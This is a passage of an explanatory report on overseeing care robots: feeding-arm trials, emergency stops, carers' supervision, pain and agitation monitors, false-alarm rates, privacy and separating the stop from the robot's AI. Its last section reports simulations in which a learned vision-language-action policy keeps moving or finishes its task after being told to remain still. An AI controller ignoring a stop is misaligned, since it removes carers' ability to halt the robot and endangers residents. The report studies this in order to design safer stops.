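In their campus study, Nanavati and colleagues recorded who solved each problem. Five participants and one community researcher, all of whom need a caregiver's help to eat, each used the arm for one meal in a cafeteria, a conference room or an office.

| How the diner worked the phone or tablet | Bites eaten | Problems the diner solved | Times researchers stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
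| Voice | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Stylus | 24 | 2 | 10 |
| Stylus | 31 | 7 | 7 |
| Touch | 30 | 22 | 3 |
| Touch | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Mouth joystick | 14 | 3 | 2 |

The diners solved 47 problems themselves, although many of the 22 in the fourth row were pages popping up on one man's phone. Researchers stepped in 24 times in about five hours of eating, or once every 12 minutes. Most of the time they were straightening the fork in the gripper, moving the plate or restarting software, not responding to danger. At home, a caregiver would have to do all this, and coming over every 12 minutes would save them little effort compared with feeding the person themselves.

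The diners used the everyday controls far more than the emergency stop. One man started the arm moving toward his mouth after the fork had failed to pick up any food, so he paused the arm and sent it back. Two others dealt with a stalled robot by pausing it and pressing "back". The team had designed these controls with a community researcher, who described aloud what he wanted while they drew the screen in front of him.

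Automation can undo a retreat, as happened when the first participant pressed "back" by mistake while the fork was at his mouth. The arm withdrew to the position from which it looks for a face, found his, and moved straight towards him again because he had set the app to continue automatically. The team fixed this before the next meal. If he had pressed the button because he was choking, the arm would have returned while he was coughing. The robot should therefore always switch off automatic continuation when a resident requests a retreat.

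People pressed the emergency stop in three of the six meals. Besides the researcher's failed press and the diner's successful one, a woman hit the button by accident. Each time, researchers had to restart the software before the meal could continue. Three presses are too few to estimate a failure rate. Accidental presses will be common if the button is large and close enough for a disabled person to hit easily, which is another reason to make recovery from a stop quick.

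### Ten meals at home

The community researcher with the mouth joystick then used the arm at home for two meals a day over five days. He ate in his wheelchair on some days and in bed on others, with the arm to his right, to his left or in front of him. Before each meal, the researchers placed the stop button near him.

The button took up space that the arm needed. His joystick was already near his face, and his laptop or phone stood in front of him, often on a hospital table at face height. With the button added, the arm had so little room that he sometimes described its movements as "threading a needle", and at times he asked a caregiver or researcher to move the laptop or joystick. Moving the button further away would have given the arm more room but made the button harder for him to hit. A switch beside a cheek or under a foot, on the side away from the robot, might ease this conflict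 for residents who can use one.

He often took over from the robot. When it had trouble finding his face, he steered the fork to his mouth himself, which at first took many separate movements. He then changed the arm's resting position so that he could bring the fork to his lips by turning a single joint with one button. The robot brought at least 80 per cent of the bites to his mouth by itself in six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80 per cent by itself in five.

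An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a caregiver stands by to help occasionally. During one meal, his caregiver did the laundry. When a caregiver is out of the room, the resident is the only person watching the fork, so his own ability to stop the robot matters most. But researchers stayed at every meal, so the trial does not show how he would have managed with only a caregiver in the next room.

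### A second person's finger on the button

At the campus meals, one researcher ate with the diner, another took notes and a third watched the software, ready to shut it down. Any of them could step in if the diner asked, if the robot behaved dangerously or if the diner looked distressed. A care home can provide at most one carer with a button, who has to decide alone whether to step in.

The dance workshops in *Somatic Safety* show how difficult this decision is even for someone whose only job is to make it. In five three-day workshops, Steve Benford's team studied professional dancers, some of them disabled, as they improvised with two linked robot arms. One dancer guided the first arm by hand, and the second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Each arm had its own emergency stop, held by a different person.

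In one improvisation, the dancer guiding the first arm kept her eyes shut, and her partner turned away from the second arm. Its gripper brushed the partner's back. The woman with the stop button tensed her shoulders, grimaced and kept her hand over the button, but did not press it. She said afterwards that she had felt uncomfortable but believed the dancer had taken the risk on purpose. The dancer described it as "one of the nicest moments" with the robot.

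When she did press the button, in the incident timed earlier in this report, the dancer had not chosen to take any risk. The dancer was leaning back on cushions with prostheses off, watching a test, when the team mistakenly played a recording from one arm on the other. The cushions, which were there for safety, made it harder to get away. In the ten seconds before she pressed the button, people glanced at one another, and the person at the computer stood up and made a worried noise, but nobody spoke. In the discussion afterwards, the team noted that each person in the room would have stopped the robot at a different moment.

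In a care home, anyone who is uneasy should say so aloud, without waiting for the person who holds the button. That person should practise pressing it, because the woman in the workshop was not sure that her press had worked. The team also discussed whether a robot expert or a dance expert should hold the button. The equivalent choice in care is between a technician who knows the machine and a carer who knows the resident. The carer seems the better choice because she can tell a grimace of effort from one of pain, and automatic limits can catch at least some of the robot's faults.

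The team also warns against paternalism. It treated the disabled dancers as skilled professionals learning to use new equipment, and tried not to overprotect them. Carers can be overprotective at mealtimes too. The man in the home trial said that eating with the robot might take him three times as long, but he found it "weirdly empowering". A carer who stops the arm at every wobble, or takes over because the meal is slow, deprives him of that feeling.

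The comparison with dancers has limits, because they had rehearsed with the robots and could explain afterwards which risks they had meant to take. A resident with dementia may be unable to do either. The paper's distinction between chosen and unnoticed risks still helps. A carer should be slow to interrupt a risk the resident has chosen and quick to interrupt one the resident has not noticed, and she has to know the resident well to tell the difference.

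### One carer, several robots

Robots save little labour if each needs a carer standing beside it, so care homes will want one carer to cover several. Suppose one carer covers four residents, who each use a robot for a quarter of the time, independently of one another. While any one resident's robot is working, the chance that the carer has at least one other to watch is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent.

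A care worker 20 metres down a corridor will arrive too late to prevent a jab from a feeding arm, even if she hurries. Walking that distance at 1.6 m/s takes 12.5 seconds, and an arm moving at 0.1 m/s covers 1.25 metres in that time. She will still arrive soon enough to help a resident who is hanging in a stopped lift.

A carer with a remote control in her pocket can stop a robot sooner, but if she has to select the robot first, she may pick the wrong one under stress. A button that stops every robot on the corridor avoids that mistake, but it may interrupt another resident's transfer. A care home could avoid both problems by allowing only one robot at a time to lift or walk with someone, with a carer in the room. The other robots could meanwhile do jobs that are safe to stop suddenly, such as fetching towels.

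A remote operator, who supervises the robot through cameras from another building, sees less than someone in the room. The resident in the muscle-signal trial also relied on cameras whenever the robot left his room. He found it hard to judge the distance between the gripper and objects until the researchers added more camera views. An operator would also have to notice from a screen that a resident is uncomfortable.

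The connection also delays a remote operator's stop command. With a video delay of 0.3 seconds, a reaction time of 0.53 seconds (the average in the Japanese experiment) and 0.1 seconds for the command to travel back, the robot receives the command 0.93 seconds after the trouble begins. The two transmission times are assumptions, and a poor connection could be much slower. If the connection fails, the robot has to begin its abort procedure by itself.

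A remote operator also cannot straighten a strap, support a resident's head or pull a manual release. During a lift, someone therefore has to be close enough to reach the resident within the few minutes the FDA allows a person to stay in a sling. Remote supervision is easier to justify for a robot moving around an empty kitchen.

### Must the robot obey every "stop"?

A woman with dementia may say "stop" while a robot is lifting her out of bed because she is in pain, because she is frightened, or because she repeats the word all day. The robot cannot distinguish between these reasons, and the carer may not be able to either.

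Consent is the main argument for stopping every time the person being lifted objects. The robot is handling her body, and agreeing to the start of the lift does not commit her to the rest of it. Dementia may prevent her from weighing the benefits of getting out of bed, but she can still know that something hurts or that she does not want to be touched. A robot that continues despite her protests is using force on her, whatever its designers intended.

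A resident's "stop" may be the only sign of a twisted strap or pinched skin that no sensor has detected. Software that tried to tell meaningful stops from habitual ones would sometimes be wrong. If it recognised 95 per cent of the meaningful ones, it would still override one in twenty. A rule that the robot always stops needs no such judgement, and carers can explain it to residents and families in one sentence.

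Those who favour exceptions can point to the half-finished transfer. If the robot obeys literally and freezes, the woman stays in the air, which is more frightening and dangerous than being lowered. They can also point to necessary care. A resident who refuses every wash will develop sores, and one who says "stop" at every spoonful will go hungry. Human carers meet such refusals daily, and they wait, distract the resident, try again later, and sometimes carry on gently.

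The first objection has a fairly good answer. To obey "stop", the robot must give up the task, but it doesn't have to freeze. It can follow the abort procedure for that phase of the lift. Once the lift is past the turning point between bed and chair, the chair is the nearest support, so the robot will finish a movement she has objected to. This exception is real but narrow. It ends as soon as she is sitting safely, and the carer can explain it to her while it happens.

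The robot should not continue when a resident objects, even if she needs the wash or the meal. A carer should decide whether to go ahead, because a carer can look at her, talk to her and change the approach. If a resident says "stop" out of habit, the robot can pause each time instead of making an emergency stop. If she says it at eight of 24 spoonfuls and each pause lasts ten seconds, the meal takes 80 seconds longer.

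### Published rules with exceptions

Some researchers have already written exceptions into rules for care robots. They call the rules SLEEC rules because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule states what the robot should do when something happens. Any number of "unless" clauses can follow, and a later clause can overrule an earlier one.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. If the robot finds the person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time. Another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

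These two rules can conflict. If the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call by the third minute but may not call until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues found this conflict with software that checks pairs of rules, and they suggest shortening the ban to one minute. They also checked the rule set as a whole and found the fall rule too restrictive for the robot's purpose.

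Read literally, a rule that requires assent forbids the robot to call for help for an unconscious person, who needs it most. A safer rule would distinguish refusal from silence and treat silence after a fall as a reason to call. During care tasks, the robot should not treat silence as permission, because a resident who says nothing while a robot undresses her has not agreed to it.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) cites a rule for a healthcare robot that is asked to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses, to protect the user's privacy, and explains why. If the user is "highly distressed", it opens them anyway. It would be harmful for a robot to treat "stop" the same way, because a resident whose first calm "stop" had no effect would learn to scream.

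*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) offers a better pattern in its rules for a robot that leads exercises. If the user stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the user did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot offers encouragement instead, or asks the user for input if it has already offered encouragement. If the exercises have caused physical problems, the robot suspends the session, and this rule overrides the others. The paper says that the robot's basic program should handle severe problems, outside these rules. The basic program should also handle a stop, so that no combination of "unless" clauses in the rules can cancel it.

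*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot that halts when the user says "pause" and waits for "resume". If the user says the garment is too tight, the robot asks whether to continue more gently or abort. If the pain persists beyond a set threshold, the robot aborts by itself and calls for assistance. Asking respects the user's choice, but the robot should stop pulling before it asks, because someone in pain may be unable to answer and someone with dementia may not follow a question with two options.

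The dressing robot calls for help without asking the person, while the home robot needs the person's agreement first. Both approaches can be right, because a carer who looks in during dressing intrudes very little, but an ambulance crew at the door is a serious intrusion for someone who has only sat down on the floor.

None of these examples covers a resident who objects in the middle of a transfer. Until someone writes and tests rules for that case, an unconditional stop followed by a rehearsed abort procedure is safer.

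### Who may restart?

Anyone in the room, including a visitor or another resident, should be able to stop the robot, because a needless stop usually does little harm if the robot has a good abort procedure. Fewer people should be able to restart it, because restarting sets a machine moving near someone's body.

After a pause, the resident should be able to continue without asking anyone, as the man in the home trial did. After an emergency stop, somebody has to check the resident and the robot first. This will usually be a carer in the room, since a remote operator cannot feel whether a strap is tight. A resident who understands the situation should also have to agree before the robot touches them again, even if the carer pressed the button.

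A carer may sometimes have to override a resident's stop. If the resident is hanging in a sling and keeps saying "stop", the carer should lower them anyway, because every alternative is worse. The carer may override the stop only to reach a safe state by the shortest route. If the resident still needs to be washed or moved afterwards, the carer can try again later, or do it by hand so that she can feel if the resident pulls away.

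The hardest case is a resident who objects to the robot every morning and cannot get up without it. The people who know the resident have to decide in advance whether the robot is the right help, drawing on the resident's own opinion as far as they can, because no software rule can settle this. Similarly, Calinescu and colleagues regard halting a robot's development as a valid outcome if developers cannot find a stable combination of abilities and rules for it.

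## How can harm or distress be noticed when nobody presses anything?

Some residents will not stop a robot even while it is hurting them. A woman with advanced dementia may not connect the pain in her shoulder with the robot pulling at her sleeve, and a man who has slumped in his chair may be unable to call out. If the carer is looking elsewhere, the harm continues until a sensor detects it or somebody comes in.

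An adverse effect is any physical or psychological harm to the resident, sudden or gradual, that the robot causes or contributes to. Who can notice it depends largely on how fast it appears. An impact is over before a carer looks up. Pain and fear build over seconds or minutes and show in the person's face, voice and movements. Sore skin and loss of strength can take weeks to develop, and each session during that time may look normal.

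| Adverse effect | Appears within | Signals | Who or what reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Milliseconds | Contact force, joint torque, motor current | Robot |
| Pinching | Milliseconds to seconds | Rising force, a stalled joint, a cry | Robot, carer |
| Choking | Seconds | Coughing or sudden silence, hands at the throat | Carer; feeding monitors only in part |
| Pain | Seconds to minutes | Words, face, voice, guarding a limb | Resident, carer, face-reading software |
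| Fear and agitation | Seconds to minutes | Pulling away, restlessness, pulse, skin response | Resident, carer, wristband |
| Fatigue | Minutes | Slower steps, more weight on the robot | Resident, carer, robot |
| Skin damage | Hours to weeks | Redness, tears, sores | Carer who looks at the skin |
| Loss of strength from too much help | Weeks | Slower standing, a growing share of the work done by the robot | Physiotherapist, carer, robot's records |
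| Dependence and withdrawal | Weeks to months | Refusing to try without the robot, less conversation, missed meals | Carers, family |

### Contact and force

Robots detect contact in three main ways. A force sensor behind the tool measures the push on the tool, joint torques or motor currents reveal a push elsewhere on the arm, and touch-sensitive skin also shows where it happened. With joint torques, the robot has to calculate the force:

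F = (J<sup>T</sup>)<sup>+</sup> × (τ − τ<sub>g</sub>)

τ is the measured joint torques, and τ<sub>g</sub> is the torques the arm needs to support only its own weight in the same pose. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that relates the motion of the joints to the motion of a chosen point on the arm. The plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, a best-fit substitute for the inverse when a matrix has no exact one.

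*Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a wheeled humanoid that guided older people along a hospital corridor. When nobody was touching the robot, the calculation still gave a median force of 1.2 newtons. That error exceeds the 1-newton limit on the Washington feeding arm, which can use such a low limit because it measures force at the fork.

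Even an accurate force reading can be hard to interpret. People who rested a forearm on the humanoid's arm pressed on it with a median force of 14.3 newtons and a maximum of about 20. They liked this kind of contact best. The arm that Škerlj and Haddadin programmed reacts at 15 newtons, so a walking guide with that setting would have reacted to some people's leaning as if it were a collision. Force limits work best where the task involves no contact, or contact at a known place and within a known range. They are a poor guide to pain, because a push that someone with a healthy shoulder barely notices can be agonising for someone with an inflamed one.

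Touch-sensitive skin produces false readings too. Park and colleagues fitted a sleeve of it to their feeding robot but did not use its readings to control the arm's movement, because a false contact could have changed the arm's path. The robot's fault monitor still received the readings.

### Sound, force and vision during a meal

A monitor that combines several signals can detect problems that a force limit would miss, such as a hand in front of the diner's face. In *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) gave a neural network 17 signals, 20 times a second. The signals covered the sound level, the force on the utensil, the torques in the arm's seven joints, and the positions of the spoon and the mouth.

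The network trained only on feedings that went well. At each moment it compresses the signals into three numbers, z, and uses them to reconstruct the range of readings it would expect. The anomaly score is

s = −log p(x)

where p(x) expresses how likely the actual readings x are within that range. The monitor raises an alarm when

s > ŝ(z) + c

Here ŝ(z) is the normal score for that stage of the feeding, and c sets the sensitivity. Some stages are harder to reconstruct than others even when nothing is wrong, so a threshold that changed with the task detected more faults than a fixed one at the same rate of false alarms.

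The researchers tested the monitor on 352 feedings with eight able-bodied people. In 160 of these, someone staged one of twelve problems, such as a knock against the spoon, a loud noise or a frozen robot. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.871, which means the monitor would give a randomly chosen faulty feeding a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one about 87 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. With only four hand-picked features (sound, one joint torque, accumulated force, and the distance from spoon to mouth), the AUC was 0.856, so the other signals and some extra training data added little.

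These results come from people aged 35 or under who acted out the faults after watching instructional videos. Real trouble with a frail diner may look different, and choking was not among the twelve problems. The monitor might flag the noise of coughing, but someone with a completely blocked airway cannot cough or speak, so the microphone would record something close to a quiet, successful bite. In the later version of the system, the monitor ran only while the robot was picking up or delivering food, so it would not have been running if a diner choked while swallowing after the spoon had withdrawn.

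The man who used this robot at home cannot speak and has difficulty chewing and swallowing. Park and colleagues had him sit upright and served him only yogurt. They suggest that future robots may need an alarm to call a carer for people like him. Until someone has tested such an alarm on real choking, a carer should stay within sight of any resident with swallowing problems.

### Reading pain from a face

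Pain usually gives an observer more time. Asking is the obvious way to find out about it, but *Faces of Pain in Dementia* explains that people in the advanced stages often cannot report it reliably. Researchers have therefore tried to measure it from facial movements. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, use an established index:

PSPI = brow lowering + max(cheek raising, lid tightening) + max(nose wrinkling, lip raising) + eyes closed

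A trained observer or a program scores closed eyes as 0 or 1 and each other facial movement from 0 to 5, for a total between 0 and 16. One study applied the index to 10,710 computer-generated pictures of invented people. Neutral faces scored 2.9 on average, faces that were talking or laughing 4.3, and faces showing pain 6.7. Since nobody in the pictures was suffering, the test shows only that software can recognise an expression of pain.

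PainChek, a phone and tablet app, is already used with patients. A carer points the camera at the person for three seconds, and the software checks for nine facial signs of pain. The carer then fills in a checklist of 33 other signs, such as groaning or resisting care. Each sign counts for one point, and a total of at least 7 indicates mild pain, 12 moderate and 16 severe. A robot that used only the face scan could count at most nine points, so it could never report more than mild pain.

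*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) compared the PainChek app with PAINAD, a scale that staff complete by observation, in 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. The correlation between the two was 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after the patient had moved, for instance from bed to chair. At rest, PainChek indicated pain in 14 per cent of assessments, while PAINAD indicated it in 40 per cent of patients. Neither scale measures pain perfectly, but the gap is wide enough that a low PainChek score at rest is only weak evidence that a patient is not in pain.

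The better agreement after movement is useful for robots that lift or dress people, because the best time to check for pain is just after the robot moves them. But the researchers did not observe personal care such as washing or dressing, when a robot would touch the resident most. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, a study in one care home, calls the app a screening tool and says nobody had yet reported whether using it improved residents' health.

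Reading faces is also harder for a camera on a working robot than for a carer holding a tablet. Leven and colleagues placed two cameras along their corridor to read emotions from walkers' faces. The light was uneven, the cameras were too far away, and people looked down as they walked. The team tried several programs and then gave up on the recordings.

### What the body showed in the Karlsruhe study

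Leven and colleagues studied how older people react to a robot's touch. Their participants were 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88, 21 of them women, none with cognitive impairment. Each walked ten metres of corridor with a TIAGo Pro robot under four conditions, in random order. An experimenter walked about two metres behind and steered the robot by remote control at no more than 0.5 m/s, less than half the participants' usual pace.

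| Contact with the robot | Median force | Skin response compared with no contact | Tension (1–5, lower is better) | Overall rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 N (error) | – | 1.08 | 8.6 |
| Hand on its wrist | 9.0 N | No clear difference | 1.17 | 8.5 |
| Linked arms | 5.9 N | Higher | 1.50 | 7.4 |
| Forearm on its forearm | 14.3 N | Higher | 1.00 | 8.9 |

The skin response is a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance, which increases when people sweat under stress. It was stronger with linked arms, which people liked least, but also with forearm contact, which they liked best. Nobody reported any tension during forearm contact, yet an alarm based on this signal could have interrupted the walk. The signal is also fragile, since the differences were clear only against a sitting baseline and the robot's motors had warmed the surface people touched.

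Among the 14 people with usable data, average heart rate rose from 78.3 to 79.0 beats per minute, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first figure was measured while people sat filling in questionnaires and the second during the session with the robot, so walking may explain the small rise. An average over a whole session could also hide a fright that lasted a few seconds.

The distance people kept from the robot matched their opinions better than their pulse did. With linked arms, they stayed toward the far end of the distance the hold allowed, at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 (closest) to 1 (farthest). In the other conditions they stayed near the middle. This result comes from only 15 people, but it suggests that a carer may learn more from seeing a resident lean or pull away than from checking her pulse.

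The study found little distress, so it cannot show whether the sensors would pick up real fear. Its participants were fit volunteers who were already interested in research. Some of Park and colleagues' disabled participants were less at ease at first. One felt threatened when the feeding robot's thick arm approached her, and another was intimidated because the robot was bigger than she was.

### Wristbands and agitation

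Agitation in dementia includes pacing, shouting and throwing things, and it often occurs during care. In *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings*, Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2025) recorded the pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement of ten patients, who wore wristbands for one to three days at a time. Models trained on a single patient classified up to 99 per cent of the data correctly, and the system gave at least six minutes' warning of an episode in every patient. A carer could use that time to postpone a wash before the robot began.

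Accuracy alone cannot show how well a detector would work on a ward. If a patient is agitated for 15 minutes a day, a detector that never raises an alarm is correct about 99 per cent of the time. The researchers also warn that nurses' notes, the usual record of when an episode began, are often imprecise.

Other researchers are more reserved. Bono, Liu and colleagues (2025) monitored 42 patients for at least a week each and wrote that no robust way to detect agitation yet existed (*Multimodal sensing and machine learning for continuous monitoring of agitation in dementia*). Malioukis, Snead and colleagues (2026) found only 13 studies that met their criteria and judged the research to be at an early stage (*Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia*). In *Physiological Profiling of Agitation in Dementia*, a study of 30 people, the signals that helped identify agitation differed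 from patient to patient and between restless movement and shouting. Time of day, movement and temperature also affected the readings, and a robot that bathes a resident changes both movement and temperature.

An agitation alarm does not show why a resident is agitated, and the cause may be pain. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites Australian records in which staff identified pain in 65.6 per cent of the people referred for behavioural symptoms. When a resident becomes agitated during robot care, the carer should first look for something that hurts, such as a strap, a seam or a badly supported arm.

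### Harm that builds up over weeks

Noticing slow harm requires comparing a resident's condition over time. British care homes use an early-warning tool called "Stop and Watch", in which carers record small changes in a resident. Nguyen, Georgara and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting "Stop and Watch" in Elderly Care with Socially Assistive Robots*, discussed the tool with 21 people at a care home, including carers, nurses, managers and robotics researchers. Participants wanted technology to track missed meals, lower fluid intake, declining mobility, low mood, less conversation, weight loss and falls. They thought software could help because these signs are subtle and build up gradually, and staff shortages and frequent changes of staff make them easy to miss. The workshop collected opinions and did not test any detector.

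All these signs can also come from illness, so a care home has to find out whether the robot contributes. Staff could record what a resident can do before the robot arrives, such as standing up from a chair or lifting a cup, and repeat the tests every month without the robot's help. The robot's data can prompt an earlier check. If a resident leans on a walking robot with 10 newtons of force in March and 40 in May, she may be weaker, more tired or more trusting of the robot. A physiotherapist can tell these apart by watching her walk.

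Park and colleagues warn that robotic help may discourage people from using abilities they still have, and that the lost exercise may worsen their health. They did not measure this. The risk is greatest when the robot does the whole task to save time, so a feeding or dressing robot should let the resident do the parts she can manage.

To find skin damage, someone has to look at the skin, especially at the heels, the tailbone and wherever a strap or the robot presses. Withdrawal is easy to overlook when a robot takes over meals, because a carer who feeds a resident three times a day notices when the resident stops finishing her food or stops talking. The home then has to schedule other times for carers to be with residents.

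### Twenty false stops for each real one

Suppose robots carry out 1,000 assisted tasks, one of which is harmful. A monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful tasks and wrongly fires on 2 per cent of safe ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where s is the share of harmful tasks it catches, f is the share of safe tasks on which it fires, and p is the share of tasks that are harmful. The monitor stops about 20 of the 999 safe tasks and has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the harmful one. That makes roughly 20 false stops for each real one, and fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms are real.

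In a home with 20 residents who each receive ten assisted tasks a day, carers would answer four false alarms daily and face one harmful task every five days. They should still check each alarm. If missing a harmful event is 100 times as bad as making a needless check, as in the earlier stop button example, checking is worthwhile even when only one alarm in 100 is real. But a carer who has found nothing wrong 20 times in a row will be tempted to finish what she is doing first. If she does, the monitor no longer saves much time.

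Residents would notice the false stops too. If the monitor assessed each spoonful separately, a meal of 24 spoonfuls would have a 38 per cent chance of at least one needless interruption, so someone who eats three such meals a day would have about one interrupted. A monitor that runs all day has more chances to be wrong. The wristband software in Badawi's study classifies one minute at a time, and if it misclassified 1 per cent of calm minutes, it would wrongly flag about 14 minutes a day for each resident.

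In a long trial by Park and colleagues, in which the first author fed himself, 16 of 444 feedings failed, and false alarms were one of the causes. The team then made the monitor less sensitive to avoid false stops in the tests with disabled people described earlier. This was reasonable with an experimenter standing by, but a care home that did the same would usually have nobody in that position. The study did not measure how false alarms affected trust, so it gives no evidence on how many a resident or carer would tolerate.

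For half its alarms to be real, the monitor in the example would have to raise a false alarm on only about one safe task in 1,000. Adding a second check is more realistic. Suppose it confirms 95 per cent of the real alarms and dismisses 90 per cent of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. There would then be two false stops in 1,000 tasks, and the robot would still detect 90 per cent of the harm.

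The second check can be a question. If a signal is doubtful, such as an odd facial expression, the robot can pause where pausing is safe and ask whether the resident is all right. If she says yes, the meal continues after a few seconds. If she does not answer, a carer comes. Strong contact should still trigger a stop at once.

### People who do not fit the model

Automatic monitoring may work worst for the people who most need it. Taati and colleagues ran the commercial program FaceReader on their generated pictures. It found no face in 29.9 per cent of the pictures of Black people in pain, compared with 3.6 per cent for White people. With neutral expressions, the failure rates were 3.7 and 0.0 per cent, so the gap was wider when people were in pain and detection mattered more. The program also missed 6.8 per cent of older faces and 1.2 per cent of younger ones.

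A leading pain-recognition model, trained partly on people with severe dementia, did about equally well on Black and White faces, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69. It did worse on old faces (0.66) than on young ones (0.73), and among older people it did worst on East Asian faces (0.62). Disability can also affect facial expressions. A stroke can paralyse one side of the face, and a resident with spasms may grimace without being in pain.

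The best solution is to compare each person with their own baseline. The pain model uses a neutral picture of the same person's face, so that wrinkles or a drooping mouth do not count as pain. Badawi's most accurate wristband models were likewise each trained on data from a single patient. Better training data also helps, but less. When Taati and colleagues added their generated images of older faces to the training set, average precision on recordings of real older people rose by 2.4 percentage points.

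A baseline can mislead if the person was already in pain when somebody recorded it. Sampson and colleagues classified the type of pain in 54 patients, and in 38 of them it was chronic. For a resident with chronic pain, the software could treat a pained face as normal. A carer who knows the resident should choose when to record the baseline, ideally after pain relief has taken effect, and renew it after a stroke or another major change. A baseline also doesn't help when the software cannot find the face. The robot should then report that it has no reading rather than treat the person as calm.

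### Privacy

A robot that monitors faces, voices and pulses collects private information during intimate care. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' workshop worried that constant monitoring would feel intrusive and that the data might reach people outside the care team. They also saw a possible benefit, because sensors could replace night checks in which a carer enters the room and wakes the resident.

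Badawi and colleagues protected their patients' privacy by blurring faces, switching off sound recording and filming only in common areas. The software kept only the positions of the patient's joints. These safeguards are good for detecting restlessness, but they prevent the system from picking up a pained expression or a cry. The most worrying moments of robot care also happen in bedrooms and bathrooms, where there were no cameras.

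A care robot can limit the intrusion by monitoring only while it is helping someone, processing images on board and deleting them straight away unless staff need them to investigate an injury. During washing, it can rely on force sensors and a carer in the room instead of cameras. These limits protect the resident's dignity, but the robot may miss some signs of harm or distress. The resident should decide whether to accept that risk where possible, though often someone else decides. In the London hospital study, only one of the 63 patients could consent personally. If a resident covers the camera or keeps turning away from it, carers should treat that as an objection, even when a relative has signed the consent form.

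### When no alarm sounds

When a monitor raises no alarm, a busy carer may wrongly assume that all is well. In the example of 1,000 tasks, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of harm from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000, but only for the kinds of harm the monitor can detect. If nobody has tested a feeding monitor on choking, its silence is no reassurance about choking, and a force sensor cannot detect loneliness. Staff can easily forget this when a display shows a green light beside a resident's name. It would be less misleading to show what the robot measured, when it last had a usable reading, and when a person last looked in.

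The robot should also ask by default, before it touches the resident and again after each main step. In the Karlsruhe study, a few spoken questions could distinguish the comfortable contact from the awkward one, but heart rate and skin response could not. Polite answers may still hide discomfort. Those participants rated every type of contact at least 4.5 out of 5 for safety, and people who depend on a care home may be just as polite. A specific question, such as "Does your shoulder hurt?", is harder to dismiss than "Is everything all right?".

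A resident with advanced dementia may answer yes to every question or not answer at all. Her carer should therefore watch her face and body during the first movement of each task, when pain is easiest to recognise. The carer should also check her skin, appetite and mood on fixed days, even if the robot has reported nothing.

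## How is the stop kept independent of the AI that drives the robot?

The software that moves a robot is a poor choice for carrying out a stop triggered by a carer or a monitor, because that software may be what has gone wrong. This matters more with a learned policy, because nobody can fully predict how it will behave in a new situation.

### How a learned policy moves a robot

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA). This is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and outputs a short batch of movements, called a chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model processes new images. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) used a VLA called π0.5, whose chunks contain 50 movements of 20 milliseconds each, or one second of motion. In the usual arrangement,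 the robot carries out 25 of them, then pauses while the model computes the next chunk.

The model needed 76 milliseconds per chunk. Another VLA, OpenVLA, took 321 milliseconds even after its developers had tuned it for speed. Neither could serve as a collision reflex, because the first force peak of an impact passes within about 20 milliseconds.

To avoid the pauses, many systems compute the next chunk while the robot is still moving. Hugging Face, which makes open AI software, describes its own such system in *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025). A policy server, which can be a separate machine on the network, computes the chunks. A small program on the robot queues them and carries them out in order, so the robot does not have to wait for the server.

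The queue also means that stopping the server does not stop the arm. In *When to Switch* (2026), the queue still held between 234 and 1,160 milliseconds of motion when a new chunk arrived, depending on the settings. An arm moving at 0.1 m/s would travel 2 to 12 cm in that time. A stop therefore has to act on the robot itself. It also has to empty the queue, or the arm might finish its old movements after someone releases the stop, when the resident may have moved.

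### A policy that keeps going

Emptying the queue is not enough if "stop" is just another instruction to the policy. *DeRail* (2026) trained a version of OpenVLA on 100 short recordings in which the correct response to "remain still" was not to move. It then let the model begin one of ten tasks in a simulator, changed the instruction to "remain still" partway through and discarded all queued movements.

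The gripper travelled 7.9 cm on average over the next 20 steps and 41 cm over 100 steps (about five seconds). In each of the 50 runs, it ended up at least 10 cm from where it was when the instruction changed.

The researchers attribute this largely to the camera images. In the training recordings, a gripper close to a bowl almost always goes on to grasp it, so the network continues the movement. A fork close to an open mouth could be just as strong a cue. In another test, five policies with no special training received "remain still" from the start instead of their real instruction, but still completed the original task in 19 to 60 per cent of attempts.

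These were simulations, the stop test covered a single policy, and more training examples might improve the result. *DeRail* also offers a partial remedy. The robot compares the position of its gripper with recordings of the tasks it knows, to find which other tasks may be drawing it off course. It then computes what the policy would do under those instructions and steers away from those actions. In one test, this raised the success rate for switching to a new task from 5.8 to 54.6 per cent. That would be useful when a resident wants peas instead of carrots, but it is far too low for a stop. When a resident says "stop", the speech software should trigger the stop function directly, without going through the policy.

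### Failures without an error message

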